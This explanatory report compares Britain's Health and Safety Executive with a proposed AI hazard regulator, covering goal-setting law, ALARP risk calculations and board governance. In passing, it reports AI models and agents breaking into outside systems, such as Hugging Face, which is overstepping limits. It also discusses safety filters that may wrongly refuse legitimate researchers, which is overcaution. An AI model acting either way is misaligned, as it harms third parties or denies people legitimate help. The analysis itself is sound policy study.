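# The Health and Safety Executive as a model for a British AI hazard regulator

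## What is the Health and Safety Executive, and why compare it with an AI regulator?

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the national regulator of workplace health and safety in Great Britain. Its inspectors visit building sites, farms, factories and chemical plants. They can order improvements, stop dangerous work and, in England and Wales, bring prosecutions. Most of their powers come from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 (the 1974 Act), which sets aims and leaves employers to choose how to meet them. In the autumn of 2026, two parliamentary committees called for a statutory regulator of artificial intelligence. This report compares such a regulator with the HSE because the HSE is one of the few British bodies that already police danger across most industries. How similar the two would be depends on details such as who pays, who has to prove what, and when an inspector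 can order work to stop.

### What the HSE covers

The HSE covers England, Scotland and Wales; Northern Ireland has its own executive. It deals with risks that arise from work, including risks to the public. It investigates if scaffolding falls into a street, for example, but not if a householder falls off a ladder at home. Work-related incidents killed 126 workers in 2025/26, according to the HSE's *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* (2026). *Safer, Not Necessarily Safe* (Nisbet, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the same statistics, adds that 104 members of the public also died.

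Local authorities share the HSE's work by enforcing the 1974 Act in most shops and offices. The HSE's board (2026) had this "co-regulation" on its agenda in January. The HSE's remit also changes. The Building Safety Regulator, which oversees the safety of tall residential buildings, used to be part of the HSE and is now a separate body.

The HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) describes it as a "Crown Non-Departmental Public Body". Ministers in the Department for Work and Pensions, which sponsors the HSE, answer for it in Parliament, but the HSE runs itself day to day.

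The HSE's method distinguishes between hazard and risk, two words that people often confuse in everyday speech. A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk combines the chance of that harm with how bad it would be. Flour dust is a hazard because breathing it can cause asthma, and HSE inspectors (2026) have been visiting large bakeries to check on it. A baker who works beside a good extractor fan runs a smaller risk from the dust than one who sweeps it up dry in a closed room. Working conditions can also be hazards. In research on stress published in November 2026, the HSE counted excessive demands, low control and poor support as hazards, which employers should find by risk assessment and then keep their staff from being exposed to.

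General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, and companies build them into products across many industries. With these models, hazard and risk can differ greatly. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (ITPro, 2026) reports that two government pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in the state's own computer systems. In July 2026 OpenAI's models used much the same capability to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The two cases differed in how the capability was used and in the strength of the barriers around the model. A law on general-purpose AI would also have to define what it covers, and Mondaq (2026), a legal commentary site, notes that there is no universally accepted definition even of AI.

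### What the Robens Committee found

The 1974 Act grew out of an inquiry that Barbara Castle, the employment secretary, set up in May 1970. She asked a committee of seven under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review all the law on safety at work. About 1,000 people were dying at work each year and half a million were being injured. The Robens Committee's report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), begins with a chapter on the system's faults, the first of which is too much law. The committee counted nine groups of statutes, covering factories, commercial premises, mines and quarries, agriculture, explosives, petroleum, nuclear installations, radioactive substances and chemical emissions. Beneath them were nearly 500 sets of detailed regulations, including 107 that ministers had issued under the Factories Act since 1960. The committee thought this volume of law did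 harm because it taught people that safety was a matter of rules that other people wrote and enforced.

Much of the law was also out of date. One set of regulations, from 1921, dealt with a way of making lead compounds that nobody used any more, and another, from 1903, covered the cutting of files by hand. The committee found that a new regulation took five years on average to get from first draft to law, and in one case fifteen (Ashton, 2022, *Why Robens?*).

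Worse, the rules often missed the causes of accidents. In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and recorded 270 reportable accidents. They could trace only 50 to a clear breach of regulations. They judged that more regulations would not have helped, because work habits, untidy sites and human error had caused most of the accidents. This is one survey of one industry, but it is a better argument than the number of statutes because it bears on whether detailed rules prevent injuries.

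Responsibility for safety at work was also divided among five government departments and seven inspectorates in England alone, and local councils did a good deal more of the work. A chemical works might be subject to four Acts, while some five million people, in schools, hospitals, airports and elsewhere, worked in places that no safety statute covered. The committee's best example is Dudgeons Wharf, where the job was to demolish some empty oil tanks. The fire brigade thought the site might be a matter for the factory inspectors. The factory inspector who came was unsure whether factory law or construction law applied and asked his superior. Two weeks later, before the question was settled, there was an explosion. The committee complained that officials had to settle whose site it was before anyone asked which expert could help, though it was careful not to blame the explosion on the legal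 confusion.

The committee concluded that Britain needed "a more effectively self-regulating system". It put the primary responsibility for safety on those who create the risks and those who work with them, but it also proposed a single national authority, a merged inspectorate, and new notices that would let inspectors demand improvements or prohibit an activity. Lawyers now call this approach goal-setting regulation, in which the law states the outcome and the company chooses and justifies the means.

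The model had critics from the start. Robens had run the Coal Board in 1966, when a colliery tip slid onto the village of Aberfan, and the disaster tribunal was highly critical of him. Iain McLean, who later studied the Aberfan papers, called his appointment to a safety inquiry "beyond satire". The Trades Union Congress wanted more inspectors and heavier fines, and in its opening evidence it refused to accept a general duty of care in place of specific legal requirements. Ashton cites the historian Chris Sirrs, who found that the committee seems to have quickly dismissed the request for inspectors and fines, and that it leaned towards the employers' proposals except on consultation with workers. The suspicion that goal-setting suits the companies therefore dates from the model's beginnings. Even so, the unions and the employers' confederation afterwards wrote jointly to the minister, urging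 him to legislate soon.

Maurice Macmillan told the Commons that the committee wanted one framework of law, one authority in place of the separate administrations, and protection for almost everyone at work (Hansard, 1972). The 1974 Act followed. *Reflections on Robens*, from History of OSH, dates the Health and Safety Commission to the same year and the HSE to 1975. Employers now owe general duties to their workers and to the public, so far as is "reasonably practicable", a legal test that weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes.

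Nisbet reports that worker deaths fell from 495 in 1981 to 126 in 2025/26, but this is weak evidence that Robens's reforms worked. Whole industries have closed since his inquiry, and the death rate in factories had already fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s, under the law he wanted to replace.

### Where Britain stands on AI

As of early December 2026, Britain has no general AI statute and no AI regulator. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models by voluntary agreement. American companies have given it access to major models before release, but it cannot require them to. Otherwise, existing regulators have to regulate AI with the powers they already have. In November 2025, a parliamentary committee heard that the government's deregulatory approach would fail to deal with the large-scale harm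 AI can do to human rights, Computer Weekly reported.

Labour won the 2024 election with a manifesto commitment on the safe development of the most advanced models. According to a witness whose evidence UK Parliament published, by October 2025 the consultation on the promised bill was rumoured to have slipped into the following year, and the government was describing the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The bill has not appeared. In a Lords debate of June 2026, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, on a government "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government divided the functions of the science and technology department among other departments, as the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) explains. Kanishka Narayan became minister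 for AI, with a seat at cabinet. The post is split between the Cabinet Office and the business department, as Government Technology reported in *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* (2026).

In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on AI. According to a summary on Mondaq, its main complaint is that the law applies to those who deploy AI systems but largely misses those who build them. The Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, the Equality Act does not cover dealings between businesses, and developers can use contracts to shed liability. The committee wants a bill of principles that applies from development onwards, with the detail in codes of practice. It also wants an independent statutory body to keep a public record of incidents, investigate, and punish breaches. Robens proposed a similar structure, a short law of principles supported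 by codes. Unlike his general model, the committee's proposal would require prior approval of all high-risk systems, whereas the HSE requires an official step before work starts only for certain hazardous activities.

Others in Parliament wanted to go further. Alex Sobel MP introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, and some peers proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems or data centres. The government rejected the shutdown powers. The Cabinet Office said that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access at home would not stop anyone from developing or misusing the systems elsewhere.

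Narayan set out the government's own proposals in October, after a run of incidents in which AI agents had hacked into outside systems. He promised to legislate "wherever necessary", to look at stronger legal protections, and to examine how serious incidents and near misses might be identified and reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that she could find no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in the proposals. She said that even incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack. She seems to be right about the proposals as he announced them. Narayan did acknowledge that much of the technology comes from abroad, which would be a problem for any British regulator. Its inspectors would need an invitation to enter a laboratory in San Francisco, whereas HSE inspectors don't need one to enter a building site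 in Leeds.

The fullest proposal came in November from the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, in a report titled *Guardrails for Growth*. According to a summary by the Society for Computers and Law, the committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and listed ten weaknesses for ministers to address. These include the lack of a legal right of access to models, a duty to report near misses, a power to halt unsafe development, and enough protection for whistleblowers. The proposed regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, and delay, prohibit or suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce. The scientists and the enforcers would therefore sit in separate organisations,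 whereas the HSE has its own laboratory.

On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. According to the official account, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction, and called for international agreement on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and asked AI companies to be transparent. The account includes no proposal for an AI bill or regulator. The only bill it commits the government to passing is on cyber security, and will require essential services, data centres and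 managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

### The attraction and the difficulty

The HSE is an attractive model because much of the Robens diagnosis also applies to AI. Hospitals, banks and warehouses can all use the same general-purpose model while each of their regulators looks at only part of it. Detailed rules that took five years to write would be out of date, much like the regulations on lead, because nobody would still be running the models they described. A general duty on whoever creates a risk would reach the developer, which is where the human rights committee found the gap. With hundreds of thousands of workplaces, the Robens Committee thought it impracticable to raise standards by inspecting them much more often, and wanted companies to find and control hazards themselves day to day. An AI regulator would need to rely on companies in the same way, because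 it would probably struggle to hire enough experts.

The main difficulty is that a general duty works best when people already know what good control looks like. An inspector and a builder who disagree about a fall from a roof can both consult decades of guidance on preventing falls. Nisbet stresses that the deaths of 2025/26 came from long-established hazards with well-understood controls, and that this makes enforcement against a company more likely after an accident. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have no such established practice. The business committee heard that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, and witnesses told the human rights committee about language models whose behaviour nobody can fully understand or predict. A duty to take reasonable precautions may mean little when nobody yet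 knows which precautions work. But some of the hazards of 1970 also looked unfamiliar at the time. Asbestosis killed 112 people in 1968, new chemicals were coming into use at a rate that alarmed the Robens committee, and the chief inspector of factories wrote that his staff now faced an industrial system in which "virtually anything is possible".

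## How does a duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" work?

The general duties in the 1974 Act are not limited to particular hazards, so they cover new dangers at work as soon as they arise. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees. Section 3 requires employers to run their businesses without exposing other people, such as customers and neighbours, to risks to their health or safety. Both duties apply only "so far as is reasonably practicable", as does a related duty in section 6 on those who supply equipment for work, so how much a company must do depends on how the courts and the HSE interpret those words.

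Section 3 would matter most to a frontier developer, because most of the people its models might harm are not its employees. The courts have ruled that "risk" in this section means the possibility of danger rather than actual danger, according to *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the HSE's explanation of how it decides what to control and how strictly. A company can therefore break the law before anyone gets hurt. Elliott and Appleby stress in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that the penalties are criminal, not civil.

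These duties already cover some uses of AI. In January 2026 the HSE's board noted that employers must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including any from AI. A warehouse operator whose scheduling software sets a dangerous pace of work would be accountable for the danger, though the company that wrote the software might not be.

### Weighing the risk against the cost

The leading case on "reasonably practicable", *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), is older than the Act. It concerned a miner who died when part of an underground roadway fell in. The Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the "sacrifice", in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

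A duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a guard rail costs £15,000 and prevents injuries valued at £10,000. The rail would fail a cost-benefit test, but the law would probably require it, because £15,000 is not grossly more than £10,000.

Nobody has settled how far a precaution's cost must exceed its benefit to be "grossly" disproportionate. The HSE tells its inspectors that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors to consider, and that it has no formula of its own. Its nuclear specialists start from figures that the HSE gave in 1987 to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station. For risks to workers, a company could refuse a precaution only if it cost more than three times its benefit. For risks to the public, the threshold was twice the benefit where the risk was low and ten times where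 it was high. The HSE's specialists in chemical plants and other major hazards use similar rules of thumb.

In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every part of the offence, but under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In 1975 an MP asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. Harold Walker, who answered for the employment department, refused, reasoning that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because the duty obliges them to (Hansard, 1975). That is fair to companies that have considered it, but the others will struggle to prove their case in court.

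### From general duty to detailed rules

A roofer can't work out from a duty this general which precautions to take, so more detailed documents supplement it. Guidance gives advice on good practice and is not binding. An Approved Code of Practice has more force. If the prosecution proves that a company departed from the code, the court can find the company at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way. Regulations are law. Some set a goal, some specify a precaution, and some require a procedure, such as writing a risk assessment or obtaining a licence.

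The HSE tries to add no more detail to the general duties than a hazard needs. In 2001 it set out the order in which it considers the options. It relies on the general duties unless enforcing them has failed, the public wants something more explicit, or it is very unclear what they require. It then tries guidance. A code suits a field where technology is changing quickly, because a company may still use a different method that works as well. Detailed regulations may be right for serious risks, or for new hazards that companies ought to treat consistently. Licences and safety cases come last because they take up so much of everyone's time. The HSE still seems to follow this order, since it now says it would propose stricter duties only if guidance, a voluntary code or a British Standard could not protect people adequately.

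Good practice can become a legal requirement, as it did with pottery glazes. Glazes made with raw lead compounds used to poison the workers who handled them. Glazes with less lead, or with lead in a form that the body absorbs less easily, became accepted good practice, and the law then banned the rest.

The HSE has so far published guidance on engineered stone, a material for kitchen worktops, and plans more than 1,000 visits to workshops over twelve months. Cutting the stone dry can expose a worker to five to ten times as much silica dust as cutting it wet, and the dust causes silicosis, an incurable lung disease. Employers in the trade always had a duty to control the dust, but they now know that the HSE will not accept dry cutting as a way of meeting it.

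### How much risk is too much?

The test in *Edwards* compares a precaution with its cost. It does not settle whether a company should carry on at all if the danger remains high after every sensible precaution. The HSE addresses that question with a framework that it first published in 1988 for nuclear power stations and later extended to all work. The framework sorts risks into three regions.

The HSE would rule out an activity whose risks fall in the unacceptable region, whatever its benefits, unless the company can reduce the risks or there are exceptional reasons to allow it. Risks in the broadly acceptable region are about as small as those that people ignore in daily life, and the HSE does not usually ask companies to reduce them further. The tolerable region lies between the two. People put up with these risks for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, on the understanding that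 the company assesses them properly, reviews them, and keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk can be called tolerable even if some of the people exposed to it have not agreed to it.

For deaths, the HSE puts numbers on the boundaries:

| Boundary | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between broadly acceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Between tolerable and unacceptable | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |

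Each figure is one person's chance of dying from the activity in a year. The HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, only about one worker in 21,000 died in 1999/2000. Most industries are well inside the tolerable region, where the question is whether one more precaution is worth its cost.

Individual risk is a poor measure of disasters, because an accident can kill many people at once even if each person's chance of dying in it is small. The HSE therefore has a separate criterion for disasters, under which an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live close to large industrial installations. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after Parliament had discussed it and the operators had made improvements. The figure is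 thus based on a political decision about one place, and the HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial sites. It may not suit other disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a football ground.

The criterion is also weaker in practice than it looks. The HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers chemical works and similar sites, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the only concern is the number of people who might die in a single accident. Some safety engineers, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, doubt how industry uses the limits in general. The framework is nevertheless still in use. The HSE said in 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles, and tolerability is central to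 the decisions of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

### The price of preventing an explosion

The HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example of how much a company should spend to remove a risk. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at one in 100,000 a year, and the plant has a life of 25 years.

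The chance of an explosion during the plant's life is one in 4,000. The HSE multiplies the number of casualties by a value for preventing each one, at 2003 prices, and then by that chance.

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
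| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

The value placed on preventing a death reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, rather than the price of a life. If the average person would pay £10 to cut their chance of death by one in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent, on average, one death among them.

The HSE then multiplies the total by a disproportion factor, to allow for the word "gross" in the legal test. It thinks a factor above ten is unlikely even for an explosion this bad. Ten times £9,283 is about £93,000, so a new control system that removed the risk for £80,000 would probably be compulsory, and one that cost £800,000 would not. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

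The sum is small for a plant that could kill 20 people because the explosion is so unlikely. Engineers can defend their estimate of that likelihood with evidence such as the known failure rates of components. The HSE calls the method a coarse way of screening options. It does not let a company use the result to justify a risk in the unacceptable region, and it lets a company depart from established good practice only if the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

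### The same calculation for an AI model

Suppose a developer is considering a £2 million filter to block requests for help with making a biological weapon. The model will be in use for two years, an attack would kill 1,000 people, and the filter would halve the chance of an attack. These figures are invented. Only the value of preventing a death and the factor of ten come from the HSE.

One attack would cause deaths valued at about £1.34 billion. The filter's benefit is that sum multiplied by the chance of an attack over two years, then halved.

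| Assumed chance of an attack, per year | Benefit of the filter | Ten times the benefit | Must the developer spend £2 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £13,368 | About £134,000 | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | £133,680 | About £1.3 million | No, but it is close |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1,336,800 | About £13.4 million | Yes |

If the assumed chance of the attack rises a hundredfold, so does the sum that the developer may have to spend. The calculation for the chemical plant is just as sensitive, but engineers can narrow the range with evidence such as failure rates. No failure rates exist for the attack, and two competent experts could easily differ by a factor of 100 in their estimates of its chance.

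At the top of the range, a one in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is well above the HSE's limit of one in 5,000 for accidents that kill 50 or more. The filter would only bring it down to one in 2,000, so if the limit applied to AI, the developer would have to find better safeguards or withdraw the model. Yet if everyone in a population of 70 million were equally exposed, each person's risk of dying in the attack would be about one in 70 million a year even without the filter, far inside the broadly acceptable region. The individual limits are therefore close to useless for this kind of danger. A regulator would have to rely on the criterion for multiple deaths, which the HSE derived from one industrial area and does not enforce on its own.

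Other inputs are missing besides the probability. Nobody knows how many people an attack would kill, or how well the filter would hold up against someone determined to get round it. The model might make little difference to an attacker who could get the same help elsewhere. Even the lifetime is uncertain, because a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot take back the copies.

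The HSE has a rule for uncertain inputs, and it works against the developer. According to the checklist, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If a precaution costs more than the limit, but by less than the uncertainty in the figures, the HSE does not accept this as a compelling reason to leave the precaution out unless the company has already used the most cautious figures. In the first row of the table, the filter costs 15 times the limit, but the probability is uncertain by a factor of 100. A developer that assumed one in 100,000 would therefore not have made its case. It would have to use the highest probability in the range, and would then have to buy the filter. But somebody still has to decide how high the range goes. If one in 100 is a serious possibility, the developer may have to spend £134 million.

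Costs are easier to estimate, and some arguments that AI companies might make about them would fail under the HSE's rules. Whether a company can afford a precaution is irrelevant, so a start-up would be held to the same standard as a larger company. A company also does not have to consider risks outside its control. The HSE's example is a railway that raises its fares, which does not have to take into account that some passengers will switch to driving, which is more dangerous. By the same logic, a developer could probably not justify leaving out a filter by predicting that the filter would drive users to a less careful rival.

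The rule that a company may count only its own costs also fits AI badly. If the filter wrongly refused to help a vaccine researcher, the harm to her work would not count, except perhaps as lost business for the developer. Much of the burden of AI safeguards probably falls on people other than the developer, so an AI regulator that copied the rule would tend to demand filters that block too much.

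### Is the duty too vague for AI?

This example supports a serious objection to a general duty for AI. The HSE rarely needs such calculations because it starts from good practice. It expects companies to meet the accepted standard for their trade whatever the estimated risk, and in its experience this is usually enough. The HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* reserves the ALARP method for unusual work, where good practice is not yet established, and for sites where a disaster is possible, such as petrochemical and nuclear plants. Frontier AI arguably meets both conditions, so an AI regulator would routinely need a method that the HSE uses only in exceptional cases.

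The duty might then do little to settle what a developer must do. A developer could present a careful analysis that assumed a probability of one in 100,000, an inspector could present another that assumed one in 1,000, and neither could prove the other wrong. A criminal court would have to choose between them on a point that scientists have not resolved. A company also probably could not know in advance whether it was breaking the law. In its own order of options, the HSE treats high uncertainty about what the general duties require as a reason not to rely on them alone, which supports the objection.

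The HSE's partial answer is a precautionary approach that doesn't rely on the probability of harm. It takes this approach when there is good reason to think that serious harm might occur but the uncertainty is too great for an ordinary risk assessment. Good reason can be evidence from a similar activity, or a sound theory of how the harm would come about, which other experts may need to test. The HSE then constructs a credible scenario and controls the hazard as if that scenario will happen. For example, if a chemical may cause cancer, the HSE can assume that it does. Similarly, the HSE said that it would refuse a licence to a Chernobyl-type reactor because a loss of cooling water in that design can speed up the nuclear reaction, and it did not need to know how often this would happen.

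An AI regulator could treat the filter in the same way. If independent tests showed that a model gave real help with a weapon, the regulator could demand a safeguard without an agreed probability of attack. This is better than inventing a probability, but a developer and its critics will still disagree about which scenarios are credible, with the developer favouring mild ones and the critics severe ones. The approach also does nothing about dangers nobody has thought of. The HSE calls this ignorance, as distinct from uncertainty, and can suggest only that regulators consult widely and work openly.

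Putting the burden of proof on the developer also helps, because a developer knows far more than any inspector about how it trained a model, what its tests found and how people are using it. If the prosecution had to prove that a further safeguard was reasonable, the developer would gain by keeping quiet or by not running the tests. A rule like section 40, which makes the defendant prove that it could not reasonably have done more, gives the developer a reason to investigate and keep records. But the rule has force only when a prosecution is likely, and the developer is also best placed to choose assumptions that favour it. Inspectors who cannot tell a cautious estimate from a convenient one will bring few cases. For some hazards, the HSE requires the evidence before work starts, in a safety case.

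The reply most specific to AI is that the law can begin with principles and become more detailed as knowledge grows. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for frontier AI. A principle might be that systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a set procedure. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they leave companies less sure what they must do and cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, though it accepts that some requirements could be rules from the outset. It also calls for regulators and outside experts to watch closely how developers comply, and for an urgent effort to build the regulator's expertise.

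Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice and concede that anyone who rejects them might prefer more rules:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing fast.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are the best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are nevertheless better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
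- Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

The first two assumptions are hard to dispute, and they are the same facts that make the duty look vague. The weak point is the regulator, which will struggle to judge whether a developer with the wrong incentives has done enough if it lacks expertise and information. A vague duty and a weak regulator would amount to self-regulation, so close oversight is an essential part of the proposal. The last assumption is plausible for a handful of very rich companies but less so for a small firm that adapts someone else's model, though the proposal is not aimed at such firms.

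British proposals have since taken up the idea. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommended a flexible, principles-based regulator for the development of the most advanced AI in the UK. Both works come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and share an author, so this is not independent support. The bill that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants would also start from principles. The European Union put more into law at the start. Its AI Act already requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

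Health and safety law also offers a compromise between a general duty and a fixed rule. The 2000 regulations on genetically modified micro-organisms list 14 accepted principles of good practice and require laboratories to apply good practice in step with advances in science and technology. An AI law could similarly name what every developer must do, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the model from theft, and leave the method to a code that the regulator revises often. A prosecutor could then point to a definite requirement, even while experts still disagreed about the odds of a disaster.

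How quickly such a code could improve is less certain. The rules on lead glazes and stone dust became stricter because doctors could see who was falling ill and inspectors could see which workshops had avoided the illness. The worst AI accidents may be too rare to provide such evidence, and a regulator that waited for casualty figures would act too late. Its code would have to draw on tests and near misses.

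## Who governs the HSE, and who would sit on an AI regulator's board?

Since 1974, a board that includes trade unionists and people from business has approved the codes that give the general duty its detail. Officials call such a board "tripartite" because it brings together employers, workers and public bodies. An AI regulator would probably have to revise its codes more often than the HSE does, so the membership of its board would matter at least as much.

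### The Commission and the Executive

The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* created the Health and Safety Commission to make policy and the Health and Safety Executive to carry it out. A minister chose the Commission's chairman and six to nine other members. The Act originally required him to consult employers' organisations about three of these members and employees' organisations about another three. He could fill any remaining seats after consulting local authorities, professional bodies and others. In practice, the Confederation of British Industry and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, had the most say over the six reserved seats. The first chairman, Bill Simpson, had led the foundry workers' union.

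The Commission proposed regulations to ministers, approved codes of practice with their consent, and could order an inquiry after an accident. The Executive, a committee of three, headed the inspectorate. According to the *Select Committee on Regulatory Reform Second Report*, the Commission appointed the chief executive in consultation with the minister, and then two other members. It could give the Executive general directions, but could not itself decide how inspectors enforced the law in a particular case. For example, a builder on the Commission could argue for a looser rule on scaffolding but had no power to call an inspector off his own site.

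### A bargain over safety representatives

The Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977, from the Commission's early years, are an example of what each side could get from this arrangement. They let a recognised union, one the employer already negotiates with, appoint safety representatives from the workforce. The union tells the employer which workers each representative covers, and the official guidance, which the prison officers' union POA reproduces, allows this to be everyone in a category or only the union's own members. Representatives may inspect the workplace, normally every three months, investigate accidents and complaints, and talk to HSE inspectors, all on paid time. If two of them ask in writing, the employer must set up a safety committee to keep its precautions under review.

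The unions thus gained rights of inspection and sole control over who exercised them, but employers still made the decisions. A representative can object to a machine but cannot switch it off, and the committee can only advise. The regulations also place no legal duty on representatives, so one who overlooks a hazard commits no offence.

The Commission was only partly responsible for these terms, because Parliament had already settled the most disputed point. The 1974 Act originally provided for elected representatives as well as union-appointed ones, but Labour removed that provision in 1975. Workers without a recognised union had no right to consultation until 1996, and the right they got then was weaker. Union nominees on the Commission probably had little reason to press for it sooner. Any board made up of organised interests may neglect people who belong to no organisation, which is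 a bigger worry with AI than with factories.

The evidence that worker representatives prevent injuries is fairly good. In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), Reilly, Paci and Holl used a 1990 survey of British manufacturing plants and found that plants where unions chose all the workers on a joint safety committee had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than plants where managers decided about safety alone. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran reanalysed the same survey in 2007, and their results also favoured committees with at least some union-chosen members. Neither analysis proves that the committees caused the difference, since managers who welcome a union committee may be more careful to begin with. But workers with a representative may report injuries that others would not, which would make the committees look less effective than they are. Both studies cover committees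 inside factories, and the effect of union seats on the national board can't be measured the same way because there is no equivalent Britain without them.

### The merger of 2008 and the present board

The Commission and the Executive proposed their own merger. According to the law firm CMS, they felt that having two bodies confused people and weakened important announcements. The sponsoring department gave the Regulatory Reform Committee another reason, which was that the commissioners weren't responsible for monitoring finances or operational performance, as non-executive directors usually are. The *Legislative Reform (Health and Safety Executive) Order 2008* abolished both bodies and gave the Executive's name to a new one from 1 April 2008. The department put the cost of the merger at no more than £250,000, nearly all of it staff time. The Committee noted that the merger changed neither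 the substance of safety law nor its enforcement.

The current *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* keeps the earlier formula for seats on the board, which has a chair and seven to twelve other members. Ministers appoint three members after consulting employers' organisations, three after consulting employees' organisations and one after consulting local authorities. They may appoint up to four more after consulting the Scottish or Welsh ministers or other organisations, such as professional bodies. The ONR, the nuclear regulator, may put one of its own non-executives on the board.

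The April 2026 version of the HSE's *The Board and Executive Committee* lists a chair and nine other non-executives. Sarah Newton, the chair, is a former minister in the department that sponsors the HSE. Ged Nichols leads the Accord union and Claire Sullivan runs the trade union arm of the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy. Both sit on the TUC's General Council, and HSE People's *Claire Sullivan and Ged Nichols Reappointed to HSE Board* describes them as employee representatives. David Coats used to work for the TUC. Ken Rivers and Cathie Mackay come from industry, where Rivers was responsible for Shell's British refineries and Mackay managed safety for large pharmaceutical and consumer healthcare companies. Chyrel Brown's field is social housing, and Debbie Gillatt was a senior civil servant. Chris Johnson, a government chief scientific adviser, began his research career developing ways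 to investigate accidents caused by software. The ninth, Gina Radford, a doctor who became a vicar, left in September. The HSE's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions confirms new non-executive director* names Louise Hosking, who has a background in health and safety, as her successor. The HSE has also named Graham Farrant to succeed Martin Esom, who was due to leave in March.

No seat on the board is reserved for a representative of the public, although the 1974 Act protects the public as well as workers. The unions do not control who fills the workers' seats. In 2016 Paul Kenny, who had recently stepped down as general secretary of the GMB union, gave up his place on the board. Ministers filled a workers' seat with Susan Johnson, a retired fire service chief executive who had been a director of the bakery chain Greggs. Left Foot Forward's *A new appointment to the Health and Safety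 Executive* (2016) argued that her record would have suited an employers' seat. Hugh Robertson of the TUC told the magazine Hazards that the government had neither advertised Kenny's seat nor asked the TUC for candidates. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Announcement of Health and Safety Executive appointments* (2016) said that all the appointments had followed open competition.

If Robertson was right, the minister may have broken the law, unless he had consulted some other workers' organisation. But the Act required him only to consult the organisations "he considers appropriate", so he could have consulted the TUC and appointed Johnson anyway.

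### Did Robens assume too much harmony?

A tripartite board can draw on the practical knowledge of workers and employers. Roofers know which safety harness is so awkward that everybody leaves it in the van, and their employers know what a better one would cost. An official who drafts a code without their help will probably get it wrong. The board also helps to secure consent, which matters because inspectors see only a small share of workplaces, so most compliance is voluntary. A trade association will find it harder to dismiss a code that its own nominees helped to write. Rules that both sides have accepted should also be safer from a change of government. The formula for the board's membership is a modest example, since it has outlasted governments of both main parties.

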